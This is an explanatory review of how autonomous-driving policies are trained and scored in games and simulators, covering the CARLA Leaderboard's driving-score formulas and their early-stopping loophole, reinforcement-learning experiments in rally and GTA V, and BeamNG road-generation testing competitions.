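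Sony AI also credits better general driving skill and a better choice of training opponents for the improvement from the timid agent to the final one. Agents trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars, while those trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. What happened in that last week therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the new penalties. Wurman and colleagues provide better evidence. When they trained agents with parts of the collision penalty removed and other settings comparable, the agents became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsporting. Even in this comparison, the researchers counted "questionable collisions", which they call only a rough indication of the penalties that stewards might impose.

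If a road car's score counted contacts without considering fault, a policy that rams a stationary car would get the same mark as one that is hit from behind at a red light. Some driving scores try to distinguish these cases. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes a score for closed-loop tests that includes a three-level mark for avoiding at-fault collisions. The rest of the score is multiplied by this mark and other conditions, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. A policy cannot make up for that zero by driving fast or smoothly, as it could under the reward that Gao, Xu and colleagues used. Sophy's loopholes are still a reason for caution about any such rule, because a policy that trains against a formula for blame could find the collisions that the formula excuses.

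### CARLA's driving score

CARLA has a more complete set of rules than any of the games. At first its developers, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, reported how far each policy drove, on average, between infractions of a given type. In traffic, in the town and weather used for training, their reinforcement-learning policy drove 17.8 km between collisions with pedestrians, but only 420 metres between collisions with static objects such as poles and 180 metres between excursions into the opposite lane. Their imitation policy strayed into the opposite lane only once every 33.4 km, but hit a pedestrian every 6.35 km. The researchers suggest that the first policy avoided pedestrians because hitting one had reduced its reward so much in training.

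A public competition needs a single ranking, and for this the CARLA Leaderboard introduced a driving score. The score for one route is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by an infraction penalty *P* between 0 and 1. In the first two versions of the competition, whose rules stand in CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* and CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplied the penalty by a fixed factor. Running a red light had a factor of 0.70, for instance, so two red lights on a completed route gave 100 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 49. Version 2.1, which CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* sets out, uses a sum instead:

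*P* = 1 / (1 + Σ *c*ⱼ*n*ⱼ),

where *n*ⱼ is the number of infractions of type *j* and *c*ⱼ is a coefficient for how serious that type is.

| Infraction | Score after one, version 2.0 | Coefficient, version 2.1 | Score after one, version 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 50 | 1.00 | 50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 60 | 0.70 | 58.8 |
| Hitting a static object | 65 | 0.60 | 62.5 |
| Running a red light | 70 | 0.40 | 71.4 |
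| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 70 | 0.40 | 71.4 |
| Running a stop sign | 80 | 0.25 | 80 |

The scores in the table are for a car that completes the route. A single infraction lowers the score by almost the same amount in both versions. The versions differ mainly in how quickly the penalties for further infractions add up.

Neither formula's score shows which rule the car broke. Under version 2.0, a car that ran over a pedestrian scored 50 and a car that ran two red lights scored 49, so the first ranked higher. Under version 2.1, a score of 50 can belong to a car that hit a pedestrian, a car that ran four stop signs, or a car that drove flawlessly for half the route and then got stuck. These three driving policies need different fixes, and most people would allow only the last one on a road.

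For each route, the software lists every infraction by type and location, and the overall results include the number of each type per kilometre. This information is missing only when someone quotes the driving score alone. Even the Leaderboard's own example is hard to interpret, because its sample car runs a red light and leaves the route but has a penalty of 0.8, which matches the value for a stop sign.

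The multiplied score had a worse flaw, which is that a car could improve its result by giving up. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out why. Let *L* be the length of the route in kilometres, *x* the fraction that the car completes, and *I* the factor by which infractions shrink the penalty in a typical kilometre. The expected score is then roughly

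100 × *x* × *I*^(*Lx*).

Route completion grows in proportion to distance, while the infraction multiplier shrinks exponentially, so a policy that often breaks rules scores highest if it stops partway. The best stopping point, as a fraction of the route, is *x* = −1 / (*L* ln *I*), where *L* is the route length in kilometres and *I* is the average penalty multiplier per kilometre. For its own policy, the group estimated *I* at 0.43 and *L* at about 10.3 km, so the score would peak at 11.5% of the route, or 1.2 km. On a route of that length, any policy with an *I* below 0.907 would score higher by stopping early.

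They then tested this by making the car stop after 1.5 km. Route completion fell from 68.53% to 11.47%, but the driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, even though the driving software was the same. Zimmerlin and colleagues noted that no good entry on the Leaderboard at the time completed more than 18.1% of its routes, and concluded that all of them were stopping early in some way, deliberately or not. A gain of four points was large, since the top score under version 2.0 was 6.8 out of 100, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026).

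The organisers of the CARLA Leaderboard changed the formula in March 2025 because, they said, participants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their software. The new formula removes the incentive to stop early. If a policy collects infractions at a steady rate, with coefficients adding up to *k* per kilometre, its score after completing a fraction *x* of a route *L* kilometres long is 100*x* / (1 + *kLx*), which always rises with distance. For a bad driver, the rise becomes very slow, and each further offence lowers the score by less. On a completed route, a tenth collision with a pedestrian lowers the score from 10 to 9.1.

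Another remedy is to use shorter routes. In *Bench2Drive*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a CARLA benchmark of 220 routes, each about 150 metres long with a single difficult situation. They illustrate the problem with long routes using three runs that each complete 90% of the route and run zero, one or two red lights. The old formula gives these runs 90, 63 and 44.1, a spread so wide that policies become hard to compare. They also object that heavy penalties encourage excessive caution. Bench2Drive therefore also reports a success rate, the share of routes that the car finishes in time without any infraction. This rate is easy to understand but, as Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) point out in *PlanT 2.0*, it does not reflect how severe a failure was, so rolling through a stop sign counts the same as killing a pedestrian.

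Caution is hard to score. The first Leaderboard had no penalty for driving too slowly. According to Gerstenecker and colleagues, cars drove so slowly that pedestrians no longer mattered, and a planner called PlanT matched the expert driver it had learned from even though it ignored pedestrians and did not obey stop signs. Version 2.0 added a penalty for driving below a minimum speed based on nearby traffic. Scores depend on how testers apply that penalty. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that a driving model called Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 when slow driving lowers the driving score, and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's own protocol, which reports speed separately and relaxes the time limit.

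### What people count on real roads

Developers who test a policy in a real car usually count reported crashes, lane departures and interventions by the safety driver, who sits at the wheel ready to take over. None of these measures exactly matches a rule in a game.

| Count on the road | Nearest rule in a game | Where they differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported crashes | Damage flag or number of collisions | A simulator can log every touch. A crash report exists only if somebody noticed the crash and had a duty or a reason to report it. |
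| Lane departures | Out-of-bounds failure | On the road, a departure usually begins when a tyre reaches the line, which is a tolerance of about zero. |
| Interventions | None | A person ends the manoeuvre before anyone can see how it would have turned out. |

These differences matter for predictive validity because results from the game and the road can conflict even when the simulation is perfect. Suppose the car drifts 1.5 metres off centre in the example lane, both in the game and on a test track. At a tolerance of 0.85, the game run passes, but an engineer at the track records a lane departure. The two cars did the same thing, even though the mismatch looks like false confidence. Researchers have to apply the same rule in both places before they can blame a mismatch on the graphics or the tyres.

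Interventions are the hardest measure to match between games and road tests. A safety driver who takes the wheel when the car is 1.1 metres off centre does so with 5% of the car over the line. The policy might have corrected itself a moment later or driven into a ditch. Nervous drivers also intervene more often than relaxed ones, so the count partly reflects the driver's temperament. The closest equivalent in a game would be to let the run continue from the moment of takeover and see what happens, which a road test can't do.

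The game rules fall furthest short of crash statistics in measuring severity. Road safety researchers separate deaths, injuries and vehicle damage, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers singles out crashes that cause injuries. The reward that Gao, Xu and colleagues used deducts the same 10 points for any damage, and hits per kilometre, a measure that researchers have used in World Rally Championship 6, also treats all hits alike. CARLA's coefficients depend on what the car hit but not on how hard, so a pedestrian struck at 50 km/h counts the same as one struck at 5 km/h, although the car has a hundred times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed. Sophy's penalty for running into the back of another car is the exception, since it grows with the square of the speed difference. The abstract of *Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA* makes the same criticism of driving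 metrics in general, and proposes a set of scores that also covers weaving and keeping to the centre of the lane.

None of these game rules count near misses. An ego vehicle that clears an oncoming car by ten centimetres in the bend has not touched anything and may be well within the out-of-bounds tolerance. Crash reports also omit near misses, but a safety driver would probably have intervened, and a tester could detect them by calculating time to collision. In CARLA this calculation requires no extra equipment, because the simulator provides the exact position of every moving object.

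Traffic law is mostly absent from the games' scoring. Neither the GTA V reward nor the out-of-bounds rule covers red lights or right of way. CARLA's current rules cover lights, stop signs and emergency vehicles. They also penalise driving too slowly but not speeding, whereas the score in *More Than Meets the Eye?* falls according to how far and how long a car exceeds the limit. A policy that takes a bend at 80 km/h where the limit is 50 loses no points on the CARLA Leaderboard, as long as it stays on the road and hits nothing. Under the GTA V reward, it earns 60% more at each step than a policy that holds the same line at the speed limit.

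## Experiments that train and score drivers inside a game

Researchers who train a policy in a game usually score it in the same game, under the same rules. This makes it easy to compare two training methods, because everything else can stay fixed. Most of the detailed results below date from 2017 and 2018, so they reflect the methods of that time, not what software can do in a game today; Gran Turismo Sophy, for example, was beating champions by 2021.

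### Learning to drive a rally stage

A team from the car-parts maker Valeo and the French research institute Inria trained a driving policy in World Rally Championship 6. *End-to-End Driving in a Realistic Racing Game with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Perot, Jaritz and colleagues, 2017) described a first version. *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues, 2018) reported more thorough tests of a revised version.

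The 2018 policy received a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels from the front of the car, the car's speed and its own previous action. The researchers removed the turn signs and progress display that help a human player. At each step the policy chose one of 32 actions:

- 27 combined nine steering positions with no throttle, half throttle or full throttle.
- Four pulled the handbrake while steering, so that the car could drift around hairpin bends.
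- One applied the foot brake with the wheels straight.

The car couldn't use its foot brake and steer at the same time. The researchers included the throttle in more than half of the available actions to encourage speed.

They trained the policy with A3C (Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic), a form of reinforcement learning in which a network learns two things together. It learns how likely it should be to choose each action, and it learns to predict how much reward the car will collect from its present situation onwards. Suppose it predicts 600 points at the entrance to a bend. Over the next five steps the car earns 75, and the network now predicts another 540. That makes 615, which is 15 better than expected, so the program makes those five actions slightly more likely in future. (The real calculation also gives a little less weight to later rewards.)

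Nine copies of the game ran at once, three on each of three tracks, and all of them updated one shared network. The tracks were 29.6 km long in total and covered snow, mountain and coast. Successive images from one car look much alike, so using nine cars in different places gave the network more varied training data. Training lasted 140 million steps, or about 1,300 hours of driving in game time if each step was one frame at 30 frames per second.

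Each run began from a standstill at a random checkpoint. The researchers ended the run and called it a crash if the car stopped making progress or went the wrong way, which included leaving the road. Hitting a guard rail did not end the run or directly reduce the reward, but hits became rarer during training because they slowed the car down.

After training, the car averaged 72.88 km/h and covered 0.72 km per run. It hit something 5.44 times per kilometre, about once every nine seconds at that speed. Jaritz and colleagues point out that the game is hard and even the best human players collide with the scenery. That is plausible, but they give no collision rate for human players, so it is hard to judge how bad 5.44 is.

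### Two rewards for the same car

The team's main change to earlier work was to the reward. An older formula, from the researchers who introduced A3C, multiplied the car's speed *v* by the cosine of α, the angle between the car and the road. The new one also subtracted the car's distance *d* from the middle of the road:

*R* = *v* (cos α − *d*).

The older formula gives a car scraping along a guard rail at 80 km/h the same reward as a car driving at 80 in the middle of the road, because the rail runs parallel to the road and both cars point in the right direction. Perot and colleagues found that cars trained with this reward tended to slide along the rail. The new formula reduces the reward when the car is at the edge.

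Both papers compared the two rewards using the same type of network. The 2017 figures for the older reward were calculated from the differences that Perot and colleagues report.

| Comparison | Older reward | New reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017, average speed | 82.9 km/h | 88.0 km/h |
| 2017, crashes per km | 6.2 | 0.9 |
| 2018, average speed | 106.3 km/h | 91.4 km/h |
| 2018, hits per km | 9.2 | 2.3 |

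The new reward reduced collisions by 85% in the first comparison and 75% in the second, which is decent evidence that the extra term helps in this game. Its effect on speed was less consistent. In 2017 it made the car faster, which Perot and colleagues explained by saying that contact with the rail slows a car down. In 2018 it made the car slower, which Jaritz and colleagues described as an expected trade-off for fewer collisions. The later policy had a handbrake, and the tracks may have been different, but Jaritz and colleagues do not comment on the reversal. Neither paper's result is enough to support a general rule about speed.

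The new reward also shaped how the car drove, because it was highest at the centre of the road. Jaritz and colleagues observed that their car did not take bends on the inside, as a racing driver would, because it lacked anticipation and always tried to stay in the centre. They also tried two gentler versions that deducted little or nothing until the car neared the edge of the road. Both also produced far fewer hits than the older reward, although the version with no deduction on the road did worst of the three.

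They tested other choices the same way, retraining the whole network with one change at a time. Their network drove 14.3% farther per run than a smaller one from earlier research, with 13% fewer hits per kilometre, but it took longer to train. Starting runs at random checkpoints instead of the beginning of the track increased the share of the track that the cars explored by 32% on snow and 65% on the mountain. On the easier coast track, cars trained either way eventually reached the end.

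The paper does not mention repeating these training runs with different random starting values. Changing only those values can noticeably alter the results of reinforcement learning, so the larger network's modest advantage could be luck. The drop from 9.2 hits to 2.3 is less likely to be luck, especially since the 2017 comparison found a similar drop.

### New tracks and real footage

All of these figures come from the tracks the policy trained on. The researchers kept two other tracks aside to test whether it had merely memorised the training tracks. Perot and colleagues reported that their first version could drive on new tracks "to some extent". Jaritz and colleagues reported that the 2018 policy could follow them at high speed, and supported this with a video but gave no speeds or hit rates. The policy had clearly learned something general about roads, but without those figures readers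 can't tell how much worse it drove on new tracks.

To assess ordinary driving, the group also calculated a suitable speed limit for each stretch of track from the sharpness and banking of its bends, as road engineers do. It then estimated how often the car would collide with something or leave the road at those speeds. Both happened considerably less often as the car slowed. This result is more relevant to road cars than the headline average, which came from a reward that favoured speed.

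To test the policy on real footage, the researchers took driving videos from the web, cropped and shrank the images, and fed them to it. They judged its decisions "surprisingly good for such a shallow network" and noted that it handled scenes that had not appeared in training, such as oncoming cars.

This was a weak open-loop trial. The paper reports no steering error and shows only a few frames. The policy also takes the car's speed as an input, which a web video doesn't supply, and the paper doesn't explain what the researchers used instead.

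A trial like this can still expose a policy that is useless on real images, such as one that steers left on every right-hand bend. Sensible steering suggests that some of what the network learned from game images carries over to photographs. The team found that the network's steering depended mostly on the edges and curves of the road, which look fairly similar in both. This makes the result with oncoming cars less impressive, because a policy that follows road edges may choose the right steering angle without responding to the other car at all.

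The trial cannot show whether the policy would keep a real car on the road, because the policy never controlled one. Jaritz and colleagues acknowledged that this made their results partial. They concluded that training in simulation could give a network a useful starting point, but that conclusion does not cover whether the game can judge a finished policy.

### Learning from bad drivers

Learning by trial and error is slow, and a new policy begins by driving almost at random. Starting with recordings of someone else's driving can help, but a policy that copies human drivers will also copy their mistakes. Gao, Xu and colleagues addressed this problem in TORCS and GTA V with their Normalized Actor-Critic (NAC) method.

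Like many methods, NAC estimates a value *Q* for each action, which is the total reward the car can expect if it takes that action now. It turns these values into probabilities with two formulas:

*V*(*s*) = α log Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) / α)

π(*a* | *s*) = exp((*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)) / α)

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is an action, π is the probability of choosing it, and α (no longer an angle) sets how random the choice is. *V* combines the values of all the actions into one number.

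Suppose that at the start of a left-hand bend the policy can steer left, go straight or steer right, and gives all three the same value, so each has a probability of one third. In the recording, a driver steered left and earned more reward than the policy had estimated. Ordinary Q-learning raises the value of steering left. But the recording has no examples of the other two actions, and because one network produces all three values, those may rise as well. The policy can end up with higher values for all three actions without favoring the one that earned the reward.

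NAC instead moves the network in the direction

∇*Q*(left) − ∇*V* = ⅔ ∇*Q*(left) − ⅓ ∇*Q*(straight) − ⅓ ∇*Q*(right),

where ∇ stands for the change in the network's weights that would raise the value after it. This pushes the value of steering left up and pushes the other two down. If the recorded driver earned less than expected, all the signs flip, and the policy becomes less likely to do what the driver did. A second part of the update keeps the overall level of the values in line with the rewards.

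In both games, the policy received 84-by-84-pixel images, in greyscale for TORCS and in colour for GTA V. It chose from nine combinations of steering and throttle or brake in TORCS and seven in GTA V. The TORCS track was a two-lane oval. For the main comparison there, the researchers recorded 300,000 steps, nearly 17 hours of driving, from a policy that had already been trained on the track. Each method first trained a policy on the recordings alone, then continued training it as it drove.

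NAC scored highest in the first phase and reached its peak soonest in the second. DQfD, which combines Q-learning with a penalty for departing from the demonstrator's actions, came closest to it. Pure imitation followed by Q-learning did well on the recordings, but its score dropped sharply when it began to drive. Q-learning and a variant of it, both trained without recordings, started badly and improved with practice. The TORCS curves are averages over ten training runs with different random values, which makes the ranking more reliable than the comparisons in the rally game. The researchers published the scores only as curves of average total reward, so the margins between methods are harder to read than their ranking.

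The researchers then deliberately made the recordings worse by having the demonstrator choose the action it rated worst in 30%, 50% or 80% of steps. The demonstrator was driving as it made these choices, so each bad one also affected what came next. NAC still performed well, while DQfD's performance dropped and imitation's dropped further. The ranking was similar with nine hours of driving by three people who were not experts at the game, although DQfD was ahead of NAC early on.

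A toy problem illustrates the cause. On a small grid with a short path and a long path to the goal, the researchers demonstrated only the long one, and both methods learned it. When allowed to explore, NAC found the shortcut, but DQfD stayed on the long path because its imitation penalty discouraged leaving it.

The evidence from GTA V is more limited because the game ran too slowly to test every method. The group compared NAC only with DQfD, and NAC scored higher in both phases. In both games, the score was the training reward, which can rank a fast car that sometimes crashes above a slow one that never does. A higher score could therefore come from fewer crashes or from more speed. The experiments support the claim that NAC collects more of this reward from flawed recordings, but they do not establish that it drives more safely, even inside the game.

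### Copying a human on a GTA V highway

Jaladi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *End-To-End Training and Testing Gamification Framework to Learn Human Highway Driving*, used imitation alone, without a reward. A person drove along a highway in GTA V with an Xbox controller while a program saved the screen image and the control values. About 45% of the recordings showed the car in the centre of its lane. In another 20%, the driver let the car drift until its wheels began to cross the line and then steered back, to give the network examples of recovery. The rest showed the driver braking behind other vehicles.

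The researchers trained two networks on 70,000 of these images and checked them on another 15,000. One was a small network Nvidia had designed for steering. The other, VGG-19, was larger and had already been trained to recognise objects in photographs, so the researchers trained only its last few layers. Training those layers took 1 hour 25 minutes, compared with more than six hours for Nvidia's network. Both networks turned a cropped image into a steering value and a throttle value, which a virtual controller passed to the game. The researchers multiplied the steering value by 1.5 to make the car respond faster and capped the throttle at 60%.

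The experiment measured how long each network drove before the car hit another vehicle or completely left its lane. VGG-19 consistently lasted longer. But the rule was very forgiving. In the 4-metre example lane, the car's centre could be up to 3 metres from the lane's centre before a run ended, compared with 2.7 metres under the more lenient setting in the BeamNG contest.

The larger problem is that the networks changed between runs. After each run, the team adjusted the training data, for example by adding more examples of recovery if a car kept leaving its lane, and retrained both networks. This is a sensible way to build a better driver, and both networks improved, but it means the runs are not repeated measurements of the same two policies. The team was also correcting the networks for failures on the highway it used for testing. It would have gotten a much clearer answer by freezing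 both networks and running each from the same set of starting points, on a stretch of road not used in training.

The computer also limited the study. The game and the network shared one laptop graphics card, and the policy could process only 5 to 10 images per second. At 100 km/h, a car travels 2.8 to 5.6 metres between images. Jaladi and colleagues recognised that this may have hurt performance, and they left it to future work to measure how well the system drives in different scenarios and with human participants. Their study is best read as a working demonstration with a provisional ranking of two networks.

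### A 24% fall in simulated deaths

Researchers have continued to use GTA V for experiments since these early methods. bdnews24.com's *Researchers harness Grand Theft Auto's virtual mayhem to improve real-world road safety* (2026), which summarises a BBC report from November 2026, describes several uses. German engineers tested devices that warn cyclists of approaching vehicles by having volunteers ride through the game's traffic. Researchers at Eastern Michigan University tested algorithms for ethical decisions. Son Dakika (2026), a Turkish news site that also draws on the BBC, reports that these could reduce deaths by about 24%.

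An ethical decision algorithm typically deals with situations in which every available action may hurt someone, such as a choice between hitting a barrier and hitting a pedestrian. GTA V is attractive for testing one because nobody could stage such a choice on a real road. How to interpret the 24% depends almost entirely on the baseline the algorithm was compared with.

Whether a 24% cut in deaths is an improvement on ordinary braking depends on the baseline. Suppose that in 100 staged emergencies, a car that brakes hard kills 50 people and a car that doesn't react at all kills 80. An algorithm that kills 38 has cut deaths by 24% compared with braking. One that kills 61 has also cut deaths by 24%, but only compared with not reacting, and it is worse than ordinary braking.

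The choice of emergencies matters just as much. An algorithm may save many lives when a crash is already unavoidable but make no difference in the far more common cases where the car could have slowed down earlier. The result also depends on the rule for counting a simulated person as dead. In a real crash, death depends on the speed of the impact, the part of the body struck and the victim's age, which an entertainment game doesn't need to model accurately. The percentage therefore describes staged events in GTA V and shouldn't be applied to road deaths.

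### When a policy learns the game

These studies measured hits per kilometre, total reward, minutes of driving and simulated deaths, which can't be converted into one another. Even similar units can be misleading. The rally car hit something about every 184 metres while racing on snow and mountain roads, and the reinforcement-learning policy in the original CARLA experiments went 420 metres between collisions with static objects while driving through a town. Because the roads and tasks differed, these figures can't be used to judge which policy was better. Only comparisons within a study, between methods tested on the same roads under the same rules, can be trusted.

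A policy can improve its score in a game by learning things that are true only of that game. The clearest case is hitting the guard rail. At the average speeds from 2018, the car trained with the older reward would finish a 10 km stage about 55 seconds ahead of the car trained with the new one, but it would hit something 92 times instead of 23. It would still win a rally, because rallies are ranked by stage time. This is possible only because collisions have so little effect in the game, whereas a real car that had so many would probably not reach the finish.

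A policy can also come to depend on the game's timing. In World Rally Championship 6, the physics waited for each action, so the policy ran without the computing delay of a real car. In the GTA V highway study, by contrast, the slow laptop probably made both networks look worse than they were.

A driving policy can likewise learn the wrong lesson from a game's traffic. If the other cars always brake when it cuts in front of them, it can learn that cutting in is safe, and testing it among the same cars won't reveal the mistake. Something similar happened in Gran Turismo, where Sophy agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions.

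Researchers can detect some of these habits within the game by changing conditions the policy has come to rely on. They can reduce the tyres' grip, add a delay, replace the traffic or use a new track, and measure how far the score falls. A large fall would be a good reason to distrust the original score. It would be encouraging if the score fell only slightly, but the policy could still fail under changes that researchers hadn't tested.

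To go further, experiments inside a game need a driving policy that also drives a real car. Openpilot, which Leon Hillman connected to GTA V, would be a natural candidate because it can centre a car in its lane automatically, according to VICE. A tester could run the same version in the game and on a closed track, and count lane departures by the same rule in both.

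## Automated searches for roads on which a driver fails

Researchers chose where the car would drive in the experiments described so far, but another group, mostly specialists in software testing, uses a program to design the roads. Lane-keeping software drives each road in BeamNG.tech, and the program uses the result to design a harder one, until the car leaves its lane. This is the most developed use of a game engine to evaluate driving software without also training it.

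*Automatically Testing Self-Driving Cars with Search-based Procedural Content Generation* (Gambi, Müller and Fraser, 2019) describes AsFault, an early tool of this kind. It combines a search for difficult roads with a technique that many video games use to build levels automatically. Frenetic followed in 2021 with a new way of describing roads, which several later tools borrowed.

### How Frenetic looks for a failure

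Frenetic describes a road by its curvature, which is how sharply it turns at each point. A straight has a curvature of zero, and a bend with a radius of *r* metres has a curvature of 1/*r*, so a 20-metre bend has 0.05 per metre. In simplified form, a program turns a list of curvatures κ₁, κ₂, … into points on a map by taking steps of length *s*:

θₖ = θₖ₋₁ + κₖ*s*

*x*ₖ = *x*ₖ₋₁ + *s* cos θₖ

*y*ₖ = *y*ₖ₋₁ + *s* sin θₖ

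Here θ is the direction of the road in radians. With 15-metre steps, the list 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.05, 0 gives a road that starts straight, turns left by 17°, then by 43° twice, and straightens out.

Joining random points on a map often produces a tangled road. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) reports that random curvatures are much more likely to give a usable one. WOGAN, the tool it describes, needs only five curvature values per road.

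Frenetic was entered in a competition whose organisers supply the software that checks and runs each road. This software joins the points with a smooth curve and rejects any road that crosses itself, turns too sharply or leaves a map 200 metres square. A road can leave the map even when all its points are inside, because the curve can bulge between them. A rejected road does not count as a failure, but designing it wastes time. *SBST Tool Competition 2021* (Panichella, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) reports that about a quarter of Frenetic's roads were invalid in its two-hour runs, mainly because of sharp turns.

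BeamNG.tech renders each valid road in sunny weather, with two flat lanes and grass on both sides. The car has to reach the far end in the right-hand lane, and the run fails if the car breaks the out-of-bounds rule.

*Targeting failures with scenario generation* (Arcaini, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) explains that Frenetic scores a road by how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane, and tries to make that distance as large as possible. A pass or fail result would not distinguish a road on which the driver almost failed from an easy one. In the 4-metre example lane, the score is equivalent to measuring how close the car's centre came to the lane edge, or how far it went past it. At a tolerance of 0.85, where a run fails at 2.7 metres, a road on which the car strayed 1.9 metres is a better starting point than one on which it strayed 0.6 metres, although the car passed on both.

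A genetic algorithm then keeps high-scoring roads and makes new ones from them. *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (Blattner, Birchler and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual operations for Frenilla, a later tool that also encodes roads as curvatures. Crossover cuts two roads at a random place and swaps the pieces. Mutation gives a random stretch of a road a new curvature, which adds a bend. Curvature suits crossover because it doesn't depend on a road's position or direction, so part of one road can continue smoothly from part of another.

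Suppose a mutation tightens the two sharpest stretches of the example road, and the car now strays 2.3 metres instead of 1.9. A crossover then puts a longer straight before the bend, so the car reaches the bend faster, strays 2.8 metres and fails. Frenetic saves the road and continues searching, with an extra mechanism to encourage variety among its roads.

Blattner and colleagues object to using distance from the lane's centre as a score, because a good driver may deliberately go wide before turning in. Their tool, Frenilla, instead uses a neural network that predicts from a road's curvatures where a car will leave its lane. About 64% of its roads produced failures, an average of 509 in two hours of simulation. The group contrasts this with 20 to 25 for Frenetic in 2021, but the comparison is much weaker than it looks because the tests used different tolerances. The 2021 organisers set theirs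 at 85%, while the Frenilla paper gives 30% in one place and 15% in another. In the example lane, a car would fail Frenilla's test when it was 1.6 metres from the centre, or even closer at the lower tolerance.

### Four years of designing roads

The competition began in 2021 at a workshop on search-based software testing. Panichella and colleagues tested five tools on BeamNG.AI, the simulator's built-in driver. They ran each tool ten times for two hours with a speed limit of 70 km/h, and five times for five hours with no speed limit and a tolerance of 0.95. Frenetic and GABExploit found at least ten times as many failures as any of the other tools, though GABExploit found more than 120 in some runs and none in others.

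A hundred roads that all end in the same hairpin probably expose one fault a hundred times, so the organisers also wanted to measure variety. In 2021 they took the 60 metres of road around each failure and calculated how many changes it would take to turn one such piece into another, using a measure from Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*. They called the result sparseness:

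sparseness = Σᵢ maxⱼ dist(*i*, *j*) / (number of failures).

The sparseness formula takes the distance from each failure to the one least like it, then averages these distances. Frenetic scored highest. However, a single unusual road can give a high score to a tool whose failures are otherwise alike. If nine failures are identical and the tenth is 8 changes away, the sparseness is 8, the same as for ten failures that all differ from each other by 8 changes.

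In 2022 the organisers replaced sparseness with a map of features and added a second driver, the camera-based network DAVE-2. AmbieGen won that year, although WOGAN found more failures of BeamNG.AI. The 2023 version of the map, which Biagiola and colleagues describe, had four features:

- the number of different directions the road covers
- its sharpest curvature
- how much the steering angle varied
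- how close to the lane margins the car drove on average.

The organisers divided each feature into ten intervals, making 10,000 cells, and placed every failure in one of them. For each driver, a tool's score was the number of cells it filled as a share of those that any tool filled. Because the score depends on which other tools entered, researchers can't use it to compare tools from different years. Six tools had three hours per run. CRAG, which first chooses a general type of road and then works out its exact shape, won. It found an average of 43.3 failures of BeamNG.AI and 6.0 of DAVE-2.

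*SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) still based half of each tool's score on the map. The other half came from grouping similar failures and measuring how many groups the tool found and how evenly its failures were spread among them. Only three tools entered, which the organisers attribute to a new competition for testing drones. The figures below are averages per three-hour run, and the numbers of valid roads were calculated from the published percentages.

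| Tool, 2024 | Valid roads for BeamNG.AI | Failures of BeamNG.AI | Share that failed | Failures of DAVE-2 | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRAG | 305 | 41.2 | 14% | 16.8 | 0.41 |
| AmbieGenVAE | 332 | 48.8 | 15% | 2.3 | 0.24 |
| OptAngle | 360 | 167.2 | 46% | 3.0 | 0.13 |

OptAngle found about four times as many failures of BeamNG.AI as CRAG and still finished last, because its failures were much alike.

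That ranking makes sense only if more varied roads lead to more varied driving. Klikovits, Cetinkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?*, noted that nobody seemed to have tested this assumption. They published a plan to test it using 47 measures of diversity and more than 97,000 roads that two drivers had already attempted. The competition's later measures partly avoid the problem because two of the four features describe how the car drove.

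### From designing roads to choosing them

By 2025 the organisers were concerned instead about the resources needed to run so many simulations. Developers who change their code usually rerun old tests to see whether anything has broken, which is called regression testing. If they can't rerun them all, they have to choose some or decide which to run first.

The new competitions use SensoDat, a set of 32,580 roads that a driver had already attempted in BeamNG.tech. AmbieGen, Frenetic and FreneticV, an improved version of Frenetic, generated the roads. The competing tools receive only the points of each road and, for a set of training roads, whether the driver failed (organisers' slides by Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, in *SBFT/ICST Tool Competition*).

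The task in the 2025 competition was to choose roads on which the driver had failed. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools with a program that chose at random. The driver had failed on 80% of the roads chosen by the best tool, ITS4SDC, and on 38% of those chosen at random. ITS4SDC's choices took 65 seconds of simulation per failure found, compared with 156 seconds for random choices.

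A tool could score a high percentage while finding few failures. The driver failed on 74% of the roads that the DRVN Tool chose, but the tool chose only 14 per test suite on average, so it found about 10 failures. ITS4SDC chose 68 and found about 55, out of perhaps 69 in an average suite. The measure of diversity was also worse than before. It was the average curvature of the chosen roads, so twenty identical roads could score the same as twenty different ones.

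The 2026 task was to put a whole suite in order so that failures come early. The main score was the average percentage of faults detected (APFD):

APFD = 1 − Σ TFᵢ / (*nm*) + 1 / (2*n*),

where *n* is the number of roads, *m* is the number on which the driver failed and TFᵢ is the position of the *i*-th failure in the order. With ten roads and two failures, a tool scores 0.90 if it puts the failures first and 0.10 if it puts them last. Random order averages 0.50.

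Entrants could compete at either the SBFT workshop or the ICST conference, and each ranked its own entries. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues, 2026) reports one entry, and *ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) reports four.

| Tool, 2026 | Venue | Suites it managed to order | Average APFD | Simulation time to first failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
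| RoadFury | ICST | 100% | 0.80 | 52 s |
| EagleSemble | ICST | 14.5% | 0.78 | 46 s |
| RTE4SDC | ICST | 100% | 0.77 | 48 s |
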